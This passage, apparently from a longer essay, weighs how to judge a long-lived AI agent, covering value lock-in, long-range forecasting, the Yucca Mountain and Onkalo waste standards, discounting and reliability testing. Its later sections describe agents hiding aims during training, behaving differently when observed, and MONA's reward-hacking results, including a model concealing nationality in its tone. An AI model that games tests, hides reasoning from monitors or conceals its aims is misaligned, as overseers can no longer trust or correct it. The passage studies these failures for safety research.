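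Perfect storage does not guarantee stable behaviour, because the agents that act on the goals have to learn about a changing world. If AI systems store their values as people seem to, spread among habits and intuitions, then learning new facts might also change what they want. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Restart the original mind whenever a difficult case comes up, and tell it only what it needs to know to decide.
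- Brief several copies in different ways and let them debate the answer.
- Reset ordinary workers often to a state that others have tested thoroughly.
- Have less experienced copies supervise workers that need long experience for their jobs.

Voting among copies of an AI removes random drift in their values. If each of eleven copies independently had a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had drifted would be about 0.03%. But voting does nothing about an argument that persuades every copy. An institution that feared such arguments could stop its AI systems from encountering them, and in the extreme it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress.

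The briefing looks like the weakest part. A mind restarted in the year 500,000 would know nothing about the intervening half-million years, so whoever wrote its briefing could influence its verdict. Comparing copies with different briefings helps, as long as the same officials don't control all the briefings.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that an institution could prevent drift than that it could store its goals or defend itself. They are most confident about preventing drift over millions of years on Earth, because an institution that cared only about stability could let everything stagnate. They put the chance that stability is feasible for trillions of years at 20% or more, and think aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt it.

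Their argument about defence assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. Such an institution could assign a loyal AI to watch every person. At 2022 prices, renting the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock for a year would have cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be under 1% of that output. They think a dominant institution would need much less surveillance than this.

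### Immortality as one route among several

William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is looking for events that could easily have gone otherwise and whose effects would last for a large part of civilisation's future. The first immortal beings are one of his examples. Death has always limited how long one set of values can stay in power, and he imagines what might have happened if Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s. Copies of Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. (Like other uploads, though, the copies might not have trusted each other.)

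MacAskill adds that a longer life gives rulers a stronger selfish motive to hold on to power, because they could enjoy it for much longer.

He also thinks a short hold on power can grow into a permanent one. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods cover more than a million years. If the government had a 10% chance of falling in each period, it would have a 17% chance of surviving them all. If that 10% halved from one period to the next, it would have an 81% chance. With a steady 10% chance of falling in every decade, it would have almost no chance of lasting that long. The idea therefore depends on the yearly risk falling quickly.

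None of this requires immortality. MacAskill expects people to be able to design the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of their own children, so mortals could pass on their values exactly. A living person might also choose to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. Loyal AI could serve a dictator's aims after the dictator died, for as long as the AI lasted. A cure for ageing without loyal AI might add only a few years to the average dictator's rule.

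Ending death could also slow change even where nobody is trying to stop it. Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill both mention the saying that science advances one funeral at a time, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress does too. If a population died only at the 0.07% yearly rate of healthy young adults, half its members would still be alive after about 990 years. A belief that now loses half its supporters to death in forty years would then take about 25 times as long to lose them. But Sandberg, who worries more about unageing professors than about unageing dictators, says that studies of the saying have had mixed results, and scientists do sometimes change their minds.

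Stability could also protect good values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, or let an institution change only through voting or moral reflection.

### Long-lived things that change

Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's argument when MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he objects that living for ever is far from enough to take over the world or to keep the same values. Bacteria compete fiercely, and until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. People change their values within a single lifetime. Software doesn't age, but its values change too, and it "consistently rots".

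Some of the change in organisations may be an effect of death, since the members of a firm or a nation die or leave and their replacements want different things. Changes within one person's life are better evidence that an immortal's values would not stay fixed, because the same person is there throughout. But this evidence may not apply to an agent that can restore an earlier copy of itself and ask whether it approves of the changes, which no person has been able to do.

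Even an intact copy of a program from 1985 stops working, because the computers and other programs around it have changed. When engineers update it to keep up, it gradually becomes a different program. An institution with fixed goals would face the same problem. It could let its AI systems adapt and risk changing their goals, or it could stop the world around them from changing, which requires great and lasting power.

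Hanson thinks MacAskill's book offers only one way anyone could get such power, a sudden leap by a single AI that leaves everyone else behind, and he has long doubted that this will happen. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't depend on such a leap, because human-level AI would be enough if most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set up the institution and arm it. MacAskill's later essay adds that values could last even among rivals, if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer the others. Hanson also expects that even a power ruling the whole Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years, but it could still rule for a million years before then.

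Hanson and MacAskill both fear a central power that fixes its values. In his book, MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while humanity works out which ones are best. But Hanson thinks those institutions are themselves likely to cause lock-in, and he would rather let competition continue.

Lock-in can last only if engineers can give an AI the intended goals, the AI keeps them while it learns, and no rival ever becomes strong enough to dislodge it. Somebody with enough power must also want this and not change their mind before the work is finished. Hanson is right if one of these conditions always fails. One always has so far, which supports him, but nobody in the past had minds that they could copy and restore.

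Those who expect lock-in can reply that people will have many chances to bring it about. Even a 1% chance each century would mean about a 63% chance over ten thousand years. But this helps their case only if lock-in lasts. With a constant 1% chance of a new lock-in each century, the world would be locked in about 9% of the time if each episode lasted a thousand years on average, and 99% of the time if each lasted a million.

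## Why consequences over a million years are hard to evaluate

Nobody knows the chance of lock-in in a given century. To estimate it, a judge would have to forecast what an agent and the world around it will do over a very long time. She would then have to decide whether the result was good or bad overall, and how much the parts far in the future should count.

### The record of long-range forecasts

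Luke Muehlhauser checked old predictions to learn how well people predict distant events, but he learned little. His review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so it is hard to judge someone who was right half the time. In many cases nobody planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

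Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of several hundred forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. For example, they marked a 1975 forecast of the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the stations had had those antennas since 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

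The psychologist Philip Tetlock had better data because he had asked for probabilities on precise questions and kept the answers. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Participants had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years and, in 1997, also the chance that particular borders would change. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects because nobody can predict who will be president in 25 years.

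The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Question | Cases that changed within 25 years | Experts' score | Other forecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
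| Border changes | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Over 10 and 25 years, the experts on nuclear weapons even beat a method that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But the experts on borders did no better than anyone else, and as forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

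So some forecasts 25 years ahead are worth having, but the evidence is thin. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions about a calm period.

Their results on nuclear war are more worrying for a judge. In 1997 the weapons experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. No attack came, so the experts scored better. If an attack had come in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. A forecaster who dismisses a rare disaster looks skilful until it happens, so a good record in quiet years is weak evidence that she can foresee an agent's worst acts. For the hundred years ending in 2097, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%.

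People also tend to underestimate how quickly risk builds up. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who saw a real risk over five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The same mistake would be very serious over a million years, because a yearly risk of one in a million, which sounds negligible, adds up to 63%.

### Which errors grow

A million-year forecast is not always hopeless. In a chaotic system, a small error keeps doubling. If it starts at size e and doubles every D years, then after t years it is

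e × 2^(t/D).

As with long-range strategy, a thousandfold gain in precision allows for only about ten more doublings of the error. The time this adds to a forecast depends on the doubling time, D. In weather forecasting, where errors double roughly every two days, it adds less than three weeks. For the planets, it adds about 30 million years. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that a 15-metre error in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years. The error is still small after one million years, so astronomers can say roughly where the Earth will be then.

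Radioactive decay is predictable for a different reason. Nobody can say when a particular atom will decay, but atoms decay independently, so the random differences in their timing average out over a large number of them. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years. Of the 2.5 × 10^21 atoms in a gram, about 800 million will remain after a million years, and chance will change that number by only about 0.004%. An error in the half-life matters more, but a 0.1% error would still change the prediction by only about 3%.

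People copy each other, so one person's invention or religion can change what billions of others do, and individual irregularities add up instead of averaging out. People also react to forecasts. If they are warned of a shortage, they may prevent it and make an otherwise correct prediction wrong.

Physical things can be easier to predict than the societies that use them. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes the Roman aqueduct at Segovia, which supplied the town almost continuously for more than 1,800 years. Its builders could reasonably have expected the stone arches to last, but they could hardly have predicted who would be using its water centuries later.

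### A million years at Yucca Mountain

Nuclear waste regulators have had to make this kind of judgement. In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge in Nevada, as the only candidate site for burying the country's spent nuclear fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later had to decide how much radiation from the waste people living nearby could be allowed to receive, and how long that limit should apply.

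In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited radiation exposure from the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. (Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) A federal court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* had recommended protecting people at the time of greatest risk, as long as the geology was still predictable then, which the Academy thought it would be for about a million years.

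EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then to one million years. The agency had first proposed 350 millirem for the later period, but many people objected that this was unfair to future generations. International bodies already recommended that members of the public receive no more than 100 millirem from all artificial sources except medical treatment.

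The agency justified the looser limit by citing uncertainty. It did not claim that later people matter less, but the limit still allows them to receive nearly seven times the dose. If the change were treated as discounting, a given dose would count for 15% as much after 10,000 years, and that weight would stay the same for the next 990,000 years. This resembles the floor that Lloyd proposes for the weight of future lives.

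To get a licence, the Department of Energy would have to model the site over the whole period. The current requirements are in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. They treat different parts of the future very differently.

| Part of the future | What the department must do |
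|---|---|
| Rock, groundwater and climate | Vary them within cautious but reasonable limits |
| Earthquakes, volcanic activity and corrosion | Model their effects on the site, leaving out very unlikely events |
| People digging into the waste | Assume one borehole, which someone drills for water with today's methods |
| The person at risk | Assume the diet and habits of today's local residents, and two litres of contaminated well water a day |
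| Society, human biology, knowledge and technology | Hold them constant from the date of the licence application |

The department applied in 2008, so its projections assume that people in the year 500,000 will have the medicine and drilling equipment of 2008. The Academy had concluded that science could not project human society over very long periods, and the International Atomic Energy Agency thought the range of possible human behaviour too wide to model reliably. Holding people constant lets engineers compare designs without predicting who will live above them. The EPA does not believe that people will stay the same, and it warns against reading the projected doses as predictions.

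Even in the physical part, analysts make choices that matter over a million years. They may leave out any event with less than a 1-in-100-million chance per year. Such an event has at most a 0.01% chance of happening over 10,000 years, but up to a 1% chance over a million. With fifty independent events just below the cut-off, the chance that at least one would happen over a million years would be about 39%.

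The choice of average also matters. Suppose that 99 out of 100 runs of a model give a dose of 1 millirem and one run gives 20,000. The median is 1, which is under the limit, but the mean is about 201, which exceeds it. For the period after 10,000 years, the EPA first proposed using the median. Critics objected that this would hide the worst cases, and the final rule uses the mean. Anyone evaluating a powerful agent faces the same choice, and it matters more there because most of the feared harm is in the rare bad cases.

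Other countries have been more reluctant to judge a site by numbers so far ahead. When the EPA compared them in 2008, France applied a firm dose limit for 10,000 years, then used the same figure only as a reference. Sweden checked doses against a numerical standard for 1,000 years, then examined various ways the site might develop. Finland limited doses for several thousand years, then limited how much radioactive material could escape.

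### Where the repositories stand

American officials have a standard for Yucca Mountain in the year one million, but they did not foresee what politicians would do with the site within twenty years. It never opened, and *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes it as unfinished and abandoned. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Nevada's senators moved to block it permanently in August 2026, in line with the White House's plans. Commercial spent fuel and other high-level waste remain at 80 sites around the country, and the government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments, according to *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026).

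Finland is much further ahead. In October 2026 its government granted the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository, as World Nuclear News reported in *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The site, Onkalo, has room for about 3,300 copper canisters in tunnels 430 metres down, where the waste should stay isolated for at least 100,000 years. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) reports that disposal is expected to start in the first half of 2027 and that Sweden began building its own repository in January 2025. Before Onkalo can open, the operator must complete its tests and the regulator must approve them.

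The Finnish regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The regulator still wants the operator to reassess the site's safety within ten years.

### Why an agent is harder to judge than rock

The bedrock at Onkalo has to hold the waste for 100,000 years, and its 1.9-billion-year history is 19,000 times as long as that. By contrast, someone evaluating a long-lived agent can observe only a tiny fraction of the time it will operate.

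Nuclear waste also becomes less dangerous as it decays, and its amount doesn't grow after burial, whereas an agent may learn, copy itself and gain power, so the harm it could do may grow. Unlike the rock geologists study, an agent may have a reason to behave differently when it is observed.

The larger difficulty is that someone judging an agent's safety cannot simply assume that its behaviour will stay the same. The Yucca Mountain rule holds society constant for a million years, which regulators could do because they wanted to know about the mountain, not about people. If the judge held the agent's aims constant for that long, she would be assuming what she is trying to find out. She could defend that assumption if the agent had locked in its aims, but then any mistake in them would last too.

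She can still borrow from the regulators, who try to show that the dose someone receives in the year 500,000 would stay under a limit across a wide range of conditions. They don't try to predict the dose itself. This works for waste because physics limits how much there is and how fast it can move. It would work for an agent only as long as something the agent could not change limited what it could do.

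### Effects that nobody can add up

Even a harmless act has consequences that nobody can trace. The philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Small acts can also change who is born. If you delay a couple by a few minutes, they may conceive a different child. If that child and each descendant has two children, the 33rd generation, about a thousand years later, will number more than eight billion. Family trees overlap, so the real number would be lower, but after enough time the act will probably have affected who everyone is.

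Lenman argues that if an act is right only when its total consequences are better than the alternative's, we hardly ever know which acts are right, because the effects we can see are a tiny part of the total. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, meaning that we have no good grounds to say whether an act's total long-run consequences are better or worse than the alternative's.

Hilary Greaves thinks many cases are less troubling than this suggests. Helping an old man across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving him on the kerb. We have no reason to think either possibility is more likely, so they cancel out in our expectations and we can judge the act by the effects we foresee.

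But she thinks they don't cancel when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, nets that protect children from malaria also affect population growth, which may have good or bad effects long afterwards. The decision about a powerful immortal agent is of this kind. The agent might prevent human extinction, or it might keep a bad government in power for a million years. These possibilities have different causes, and we have no reason to expect them to be equally likely or important.

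Suppose that approving the agent would save 1,000 lives in the next decade. The expected long-run effect is another 10 million lives saved under one reasonable set of probabilities and 8 million lost under another. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines a rule for such cases that excludes an option only if some alternative is better under every reasonable set of probabilities. This rule allows the judge to approve or refuse, even though approval would save 1,000 lives in the next decade. Mogensen argues that, by the same reasoning, we may be unable to say that giving to a malaria charity is better than paying for treats for sick children.

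One reply is that she has to act anyway, so she should settle on the best probabilities she can. If she trusts both sets equally, approval is worth about a million lives on average. But if her trust in the optimistic set fell from 50% to 44%, approval would become the worse choice, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify choosing one figure over the other. Lenman himself doubts that an act's total consequences determine whether it is right. On that view, she could rely on ordinary duties, such as not endangering people without their consent.

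Cluelessness doesn't by itself count against immortal agents. Refusing one also has consequences that nobody can trace, and so does appointing a mortal official, whose acts will change who is born from then on. Cluelessness undermines the claim that an immortal agent is dangerous in the long run as much as the claim that it is safe.

This uncertainty can be a reason to wait, however, if waiting would bring knowledge. Suppose that in the example a ten-year delay would mean losing the 1,000 lives but would reveal which set of probabilities was right. The judge would then approve only in the good case, and waiting would be worth about 5 million lives on average, compared with one million for approving now. If the delay would reveal nothing, she would lose the 1,000 lives for no benefit.

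### How fast predictable effects fade

Some people hope to avoid cluelessness by looking for acts whose long-run effects are easier to predict, such as preventing extinction. Christian Tarsney has asked how long such effects would have to last to matter.

Tarsney considers someone with a million dollars to spend. An ordinary charity could use the money to provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Alternatively, the money could improve humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately cautious figure.

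Later events can cancel the benefit. A disaster might destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save. Or, if people had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken their place. Let r be the yearly chance of such an event, so that the donor's act still makes a difference after t years with probability e^(-rt). If the act improves the chance of survival by p, and civilisation is worth v healthy years of life each year, the expected benefit is

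p × v / r.

If v is about 6 billion, preventing extinction beats the charity only if r is below about 1 in 80 million. If humanity spreads through space, v grows enormously over time, and the threshold for r rises to just over 1 in 10,000.

In the version without space travel, the benefit would be only 0.00012 healthy years per year, or 120 over a million years, even if nothing ever cancelled it. At that rate, it would take about 83 million years to match the charity.

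The judge's decision may matter far more than how Tarsney's donor spends a million dollars. If approving an agent raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would be 6,000 healthy years of life every year. Even if that effect faded at 10% a year, the total expected loss would be 60,000 healthy years of life, six times what the charity achieves. The fading of predictable effects is therefore a good reason for small donors to doubt their influence on the far future, but a much weaker reason for someone who controls the fate of a powerful agent to ignore that future.

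Tarsney also points out that nobody knows the value of r, and that this uncertainty favours the long run. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 0.1% and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 10 billion. The average of 1/r is then about 100 million years, which is enough to favour the long run over the charity even without space travel. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1% case. Tarsney is uneasy about this because it means a small chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a large benefit that is nearly certain.

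David Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking theorem, raises a different objection, that preventing a disaster does less good if the risk of another stays high. If the risk stays at 10% a century, preventing one disaster gives humanity only about 950 more years on average before the next. People who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction often think it is quite likely, so to expect an enormous benefit they must also believe that the danger will soon fall and stay low. Lock-in could have this effect, since a government that nobody could overthrow might also prevent most disasters.

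Tarsney's model doesn't solve cluelessness, because it assumes we know the act helps. If the judge can't tell whether approving the agent makes extinction more or less likely, a low r raises the stakes but doesn't help her decide.

### When nobody knows the discount rate

Suppose the judge did know everything the agent would do. She would still have to decide how much the year one million should count, and she might be unsure of the right discount rate. Weitzman's method of averaging the weights can be written as a formula. If rate r₁ has probability p₁, r₂ has probability p₂, and so on, the average weight after t years is

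W(t) = p₁e^(-r₁t) + p₂e^(-r₂t) + ...

and the single rate that would give the same weight is -ln W(t)/t. The table shows what happens with even odds on 1% and 0.001%.

| Years from now | Average weight | Equivalent yearly rate | Share of the weight from the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.49% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.38% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.07% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.008% | almost 100% |
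| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0011% | almost 100% |

Both rates matter in the near future. After a thousand years, the 1% rate contributes almost nothing to the weight, so the lower rate determines the result. Averaging the rates instead would give 0.5%, and a weight of about 10^-2174 after a million years.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the lowest rate she takes seriously. If she cut the probability of the 0.001% rate from one half to one in a hundred, the weight of the year one million would fall fiftyfold. If she kept the probability at one half and lowered that rate to 0.0001%, the weight would rise about 8,000-fold, to 0.18. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between rates that low.

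The economist Christian Gollier found a puzzle in Weitzman's argument. Suppose the uncertain rate is the return on investment, and someone can spend £1 now to produce a benefit in a thousand years. If she averages present values, using the same two rates as before, the project is worthwhile if it will pay more than about £2. But she could instead average what the pound would grow to if she invested it. That average is about £11,000, nearly all of it from the case where the return is 1%, so by this test the project must pay more than £11,000. Averaging present values therefore favours the lowest rate, while averaging future values favours the highest. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed that the methods give the same answer once one allows for how much money is worth to people in each case, and that the discount rate should still fall towards the lowest possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

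The judge can't use investment returns to decide how much a death should count, so she is uncertain about which moral view is right. If she averaged the views, the most patient one would determine how much the far future counts, and she might reasonably ask why a view she thinks unlikely should have so much influence. Millner and Heal doubt that anyone can settle such moral disagreements objectively, so they look at ways to combine different views. Although these methods differ, all of them give very low discount rates for the long run when there is no risk.

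The expectation that people will be richer in the future is usually a reason to discount, but it can also be a reason to give some losses more weight. Rich people will pay more to keep irreplaceable things, such as a wild river or a species. Suppose our descendants are ten times as rich as we are, each pound is worth a tenth as much to them, and they would pay 32 times as much to keep the river. Its loss would then matter about three times as much to each of them as to one of us. An agent that destroyed the river to make everyone richer might be making a bad trade, even if the trade looked good at a standard discount rate.

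## How a short-sighted judge can assess a long-lived agent

A judge who cannot settle on a discount rate still has to approve or refuse the agent. She can begin by checking whether using a different rate would change her decision.

### Harm that arrives late

Suppose the agent proposes a policy that makes the world better off by 1 unit a year for 200 years and worse off by 10 units a year for ever after. Without discounting, twenty years of the harm would cancel all the good. At a constant discount rate r, the policy is worth

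(1 - 11e^(-200r))/r.

| Discount rate | Value of the first 200 years | Value of everything after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | -0.8 | about 32 |
| 1.2% | 76 | -76 | about 0 |
| 0.5% | 126 | -736 | about -610 |
| 0.1% | 181 | -8,187 | about -8,000 |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the endless harm counts for less than one year of the benefit. The policy is acceptable only at rates above (ln 11)/200, or about 1.2% a year. The median American in the telephone polls, at 3.8%, would therefore accept it, and the median expert, with a pure time preference of 0.5%, would refuse it.

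Making the harm worse does little to change the judge's decision. At a 3% discount rate, she would accept any harm below about 400 units a year, or below about 10 trillion if the harm began after 1,000 years instead of 200. The shape of the discount curve also matters. A judge who discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.05, would refuse the original policy if the harm lasted more than about 60 years.

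The judge should ask for a list of undiscounted effects by date, then work out the discount rate at which her verdict would change. If that rate is 1.2%, the decision depends on a disputed moral question. If it is 20%, nearly everyone should refuse. This method only helps with harms that somebody has foreseen.

### An AI government that discounts

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, build discounting into the definition of a safe ruler. They imagine an AI that sets things like tax rates and public spending, and want society to be able to verify its aims before giving it power. Everyone rates each possible state of society, and a formula combines the ratings into a measure of social welfare. They call the agent aligned if and only if it always acts to maximise the expected total of future welfare, discounted by a constant factor γ. They discount to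 reflect "the fact that humans prefer immediate reward".

If each step is a year and γ is 0.97 (about a 3% discount rate), the policy above would be acceptable under this definition. If the only alternative were to do nothing, an agent that refused the policy would count as misaligned. An aligned agent would stop the policy after 200 years if it could do so without giving anything up, but it would sacrifice at most about 0.8 units today to make stopping possible.

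Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker standard, under which an agent is "safe" if it very probably avoids states where even the best policy would fall short of some minimum of discounted welfare. This standard, too, can allow disasters in the far future. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1, and an action leads to 200 years at 1 followed by an eternity at 0. The discounted total is more than 99.7% of the highest possible, so the action would meet almost any minimum.

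Designers could choose a γ closer to one, but they would then need a much better model of the world. Going from 0.97 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon from about 33 years to 1,000. If the judge tolerates the same percentage loss of welfare, this change cuts the modelling error that the main proof allows by a factor of 810,000. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that their guarantees are poor when γ is near one. They can guarantee something about the near future largely because the definition gives so little weight to what happens later.

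The model also assumes that nobody is born or dies and that people's preferences never change. The two researchers accept that people might challenge the assumption about preferences. They also doubt that anyone would use their welfare-maximising agent as the main tool for social decisions, and see more promise in using the weaker standard to filter another AI's actions. However, the filter may block every action if the world model is poor.

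### Sixty million agent-years

The judge could test the agent for a long time instead of weighing consequences. Suppose she wants a 95% chance that it causes no disaster in a million years. If its yearly hazard rate h is constant, that chance is e^(-1,000,000h), so h must be about 5 in 100 million.

Engineers have written stricter requirements than that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in 10^12 hours, which means a chance of failure below about 1 in 100 million a year. The paper is about how hard it is to show that a system meets such a requirement.

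If the judge watches agents for N agent-years and sees no failure, she can rule out a hazard above h with 95% confidence when e^(-hN) is at most 0.05. That takes (ln 20)/h, or about 58 million agent-years. A single failure during the trial would raise the figure to about 92 million. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a hazard above h would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains.

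The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that self-driving cars are safe. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation from the research organisation RAND that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer than about one person per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

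Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask directly how likely the next failure is. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive a simple rule. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

By this rule, a judge needs 19 million agent-years of testing without misbehavior to give an agent a 95% chance of behaving well for a million years, about a third of the other estimate. A judge who has watched one agent behave well for 80 years can give it a 50% chance of behaving well for another 80, but only a 0.008% chance of doing so for another million.

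This arithmetic would not apply if she had grounds to believe that the agent had no dangerous fault, because a faultless agent is as safe over a million years as over one. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be faultless or to cause a disaster once every thousand years on average. After only 3,000 clean agent-years, she should be 95% sure that it is faultless. But if she adds an equally likely third possibility, a disaster every 100,000 years, the same record leaves her just under 50% sure. She cannot tell that agent from a faultless one by this test, so she would have to rule it out by understanding how the agent works. Littlewood and Strigini warn that such rare faults are common. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

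### What copies can supply

Sixty million copies of an artificial agent could produce sixty million agent-years in one year, but the calculation assumes that the hazard is the same at every age. Someone who watched sixty million people from age twenty to twenty-one would learn a lot about death at twenty but nothing about death at eighty. Similarly, watching many young copies for a year cannot show what an agent does after it has accumulated a thousand years of memories, wealth or influence.

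The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently. If every copy would misbehave once people could no longer switch it off, and none has yet reached that point, all sixty million will have clean records. Making the agents different from one another only partly solves this problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs still tended to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

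A changing world also weakens the evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a self-driving car that moves to an area where dangerous situations are less common. The engineers start out 80% confident in the car. After 200 trouble-free scenarios in the new area, their confidence rises to 84% if they have no record from the old area, or 90% if they have 1,000 trouble-free scenarios from there. Further evidence from the old area adds little, because their initial assumptions limit how much it can raise their confidence. This move to milder conditions is a much smaller change than a thousand years of history would bring.

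Simulation might produce old agents quickly, since a computer can run an agent much faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agree that cheap computing has made very long tests possible. But they add that the main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up is trustworthy. To age an agent by a thousand years, engineers would have to simulate a thousand years of people, inventions and politics convincingly enough that the agent treated them as real.

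Finally, a system's record starts over after every repair. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the fix except by running the system for a long time again. An agent that keeps learning constantly changes itself, so it may never build up a long record in its current form.

### Agents that look only a short way ahead

If the judge can't foresee what a far-sighted agent is working towards, designers could instead build an agent that does not plan far ahead. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that can run for ever but considers only the next N steps each time it acts. He expects this to make oversight easier, because the agent never starts a plan that pays off more than N steps later. Mistakes in how its designers told it to value the distant future would do no immediate harm. If people had to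 fight it, they could exploit its short sight.

The drawback is that the agent does nothing to protect the distant future. With a 50-year horizon, it would adopt the policy with the late harm because it would see only the benefits, and it would have no reason to change course for the first 150 years. It would not be aiming at the harm, which is an improvement on a hostile planner, but someone else would have to notice the problem and stop it.

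Ensuring that an agent is short-sighted is also hard. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and a co-author imagine a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward now but takes away 10 in the next round. An agent that cares only about the present round should press it. Refusing represents the behaviour they fear, in which an agent gives up reward now to get more later, perhaps by hiding its aims during training.

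They find several reasons why even an agent that doesn't care about later rounds might refuse. It might reason that its earlier selves think exactly as it does, so if it refuses, they probably did too and spared it the loss of 10. Or suppose the penalty falls on every round after the thousandth, and the agent doesn't know which round it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the thousandth has passed, it will refuse for its own immediate benefit.

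A more ordinary problem is that an agent trained on immediate rewards may come to care about more than immediate rewards. Hubinger and a co-author therefore distinguish short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking, though they admit that nobody has yet defined short-sighted thinking precisely.

### Borrowing the overseer's foresight

In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the safety of a short horizon while getting useful long-term behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards later. Under MONA, it learns only from the reward for its current step and a score from an overseer who predicts how useful that step will be. The agent can therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

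The method targets what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The team at Google DeepMind tested it in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did better on hidden ones.
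- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more harshly than an identical Welsh applicant's. The MONA model did not.
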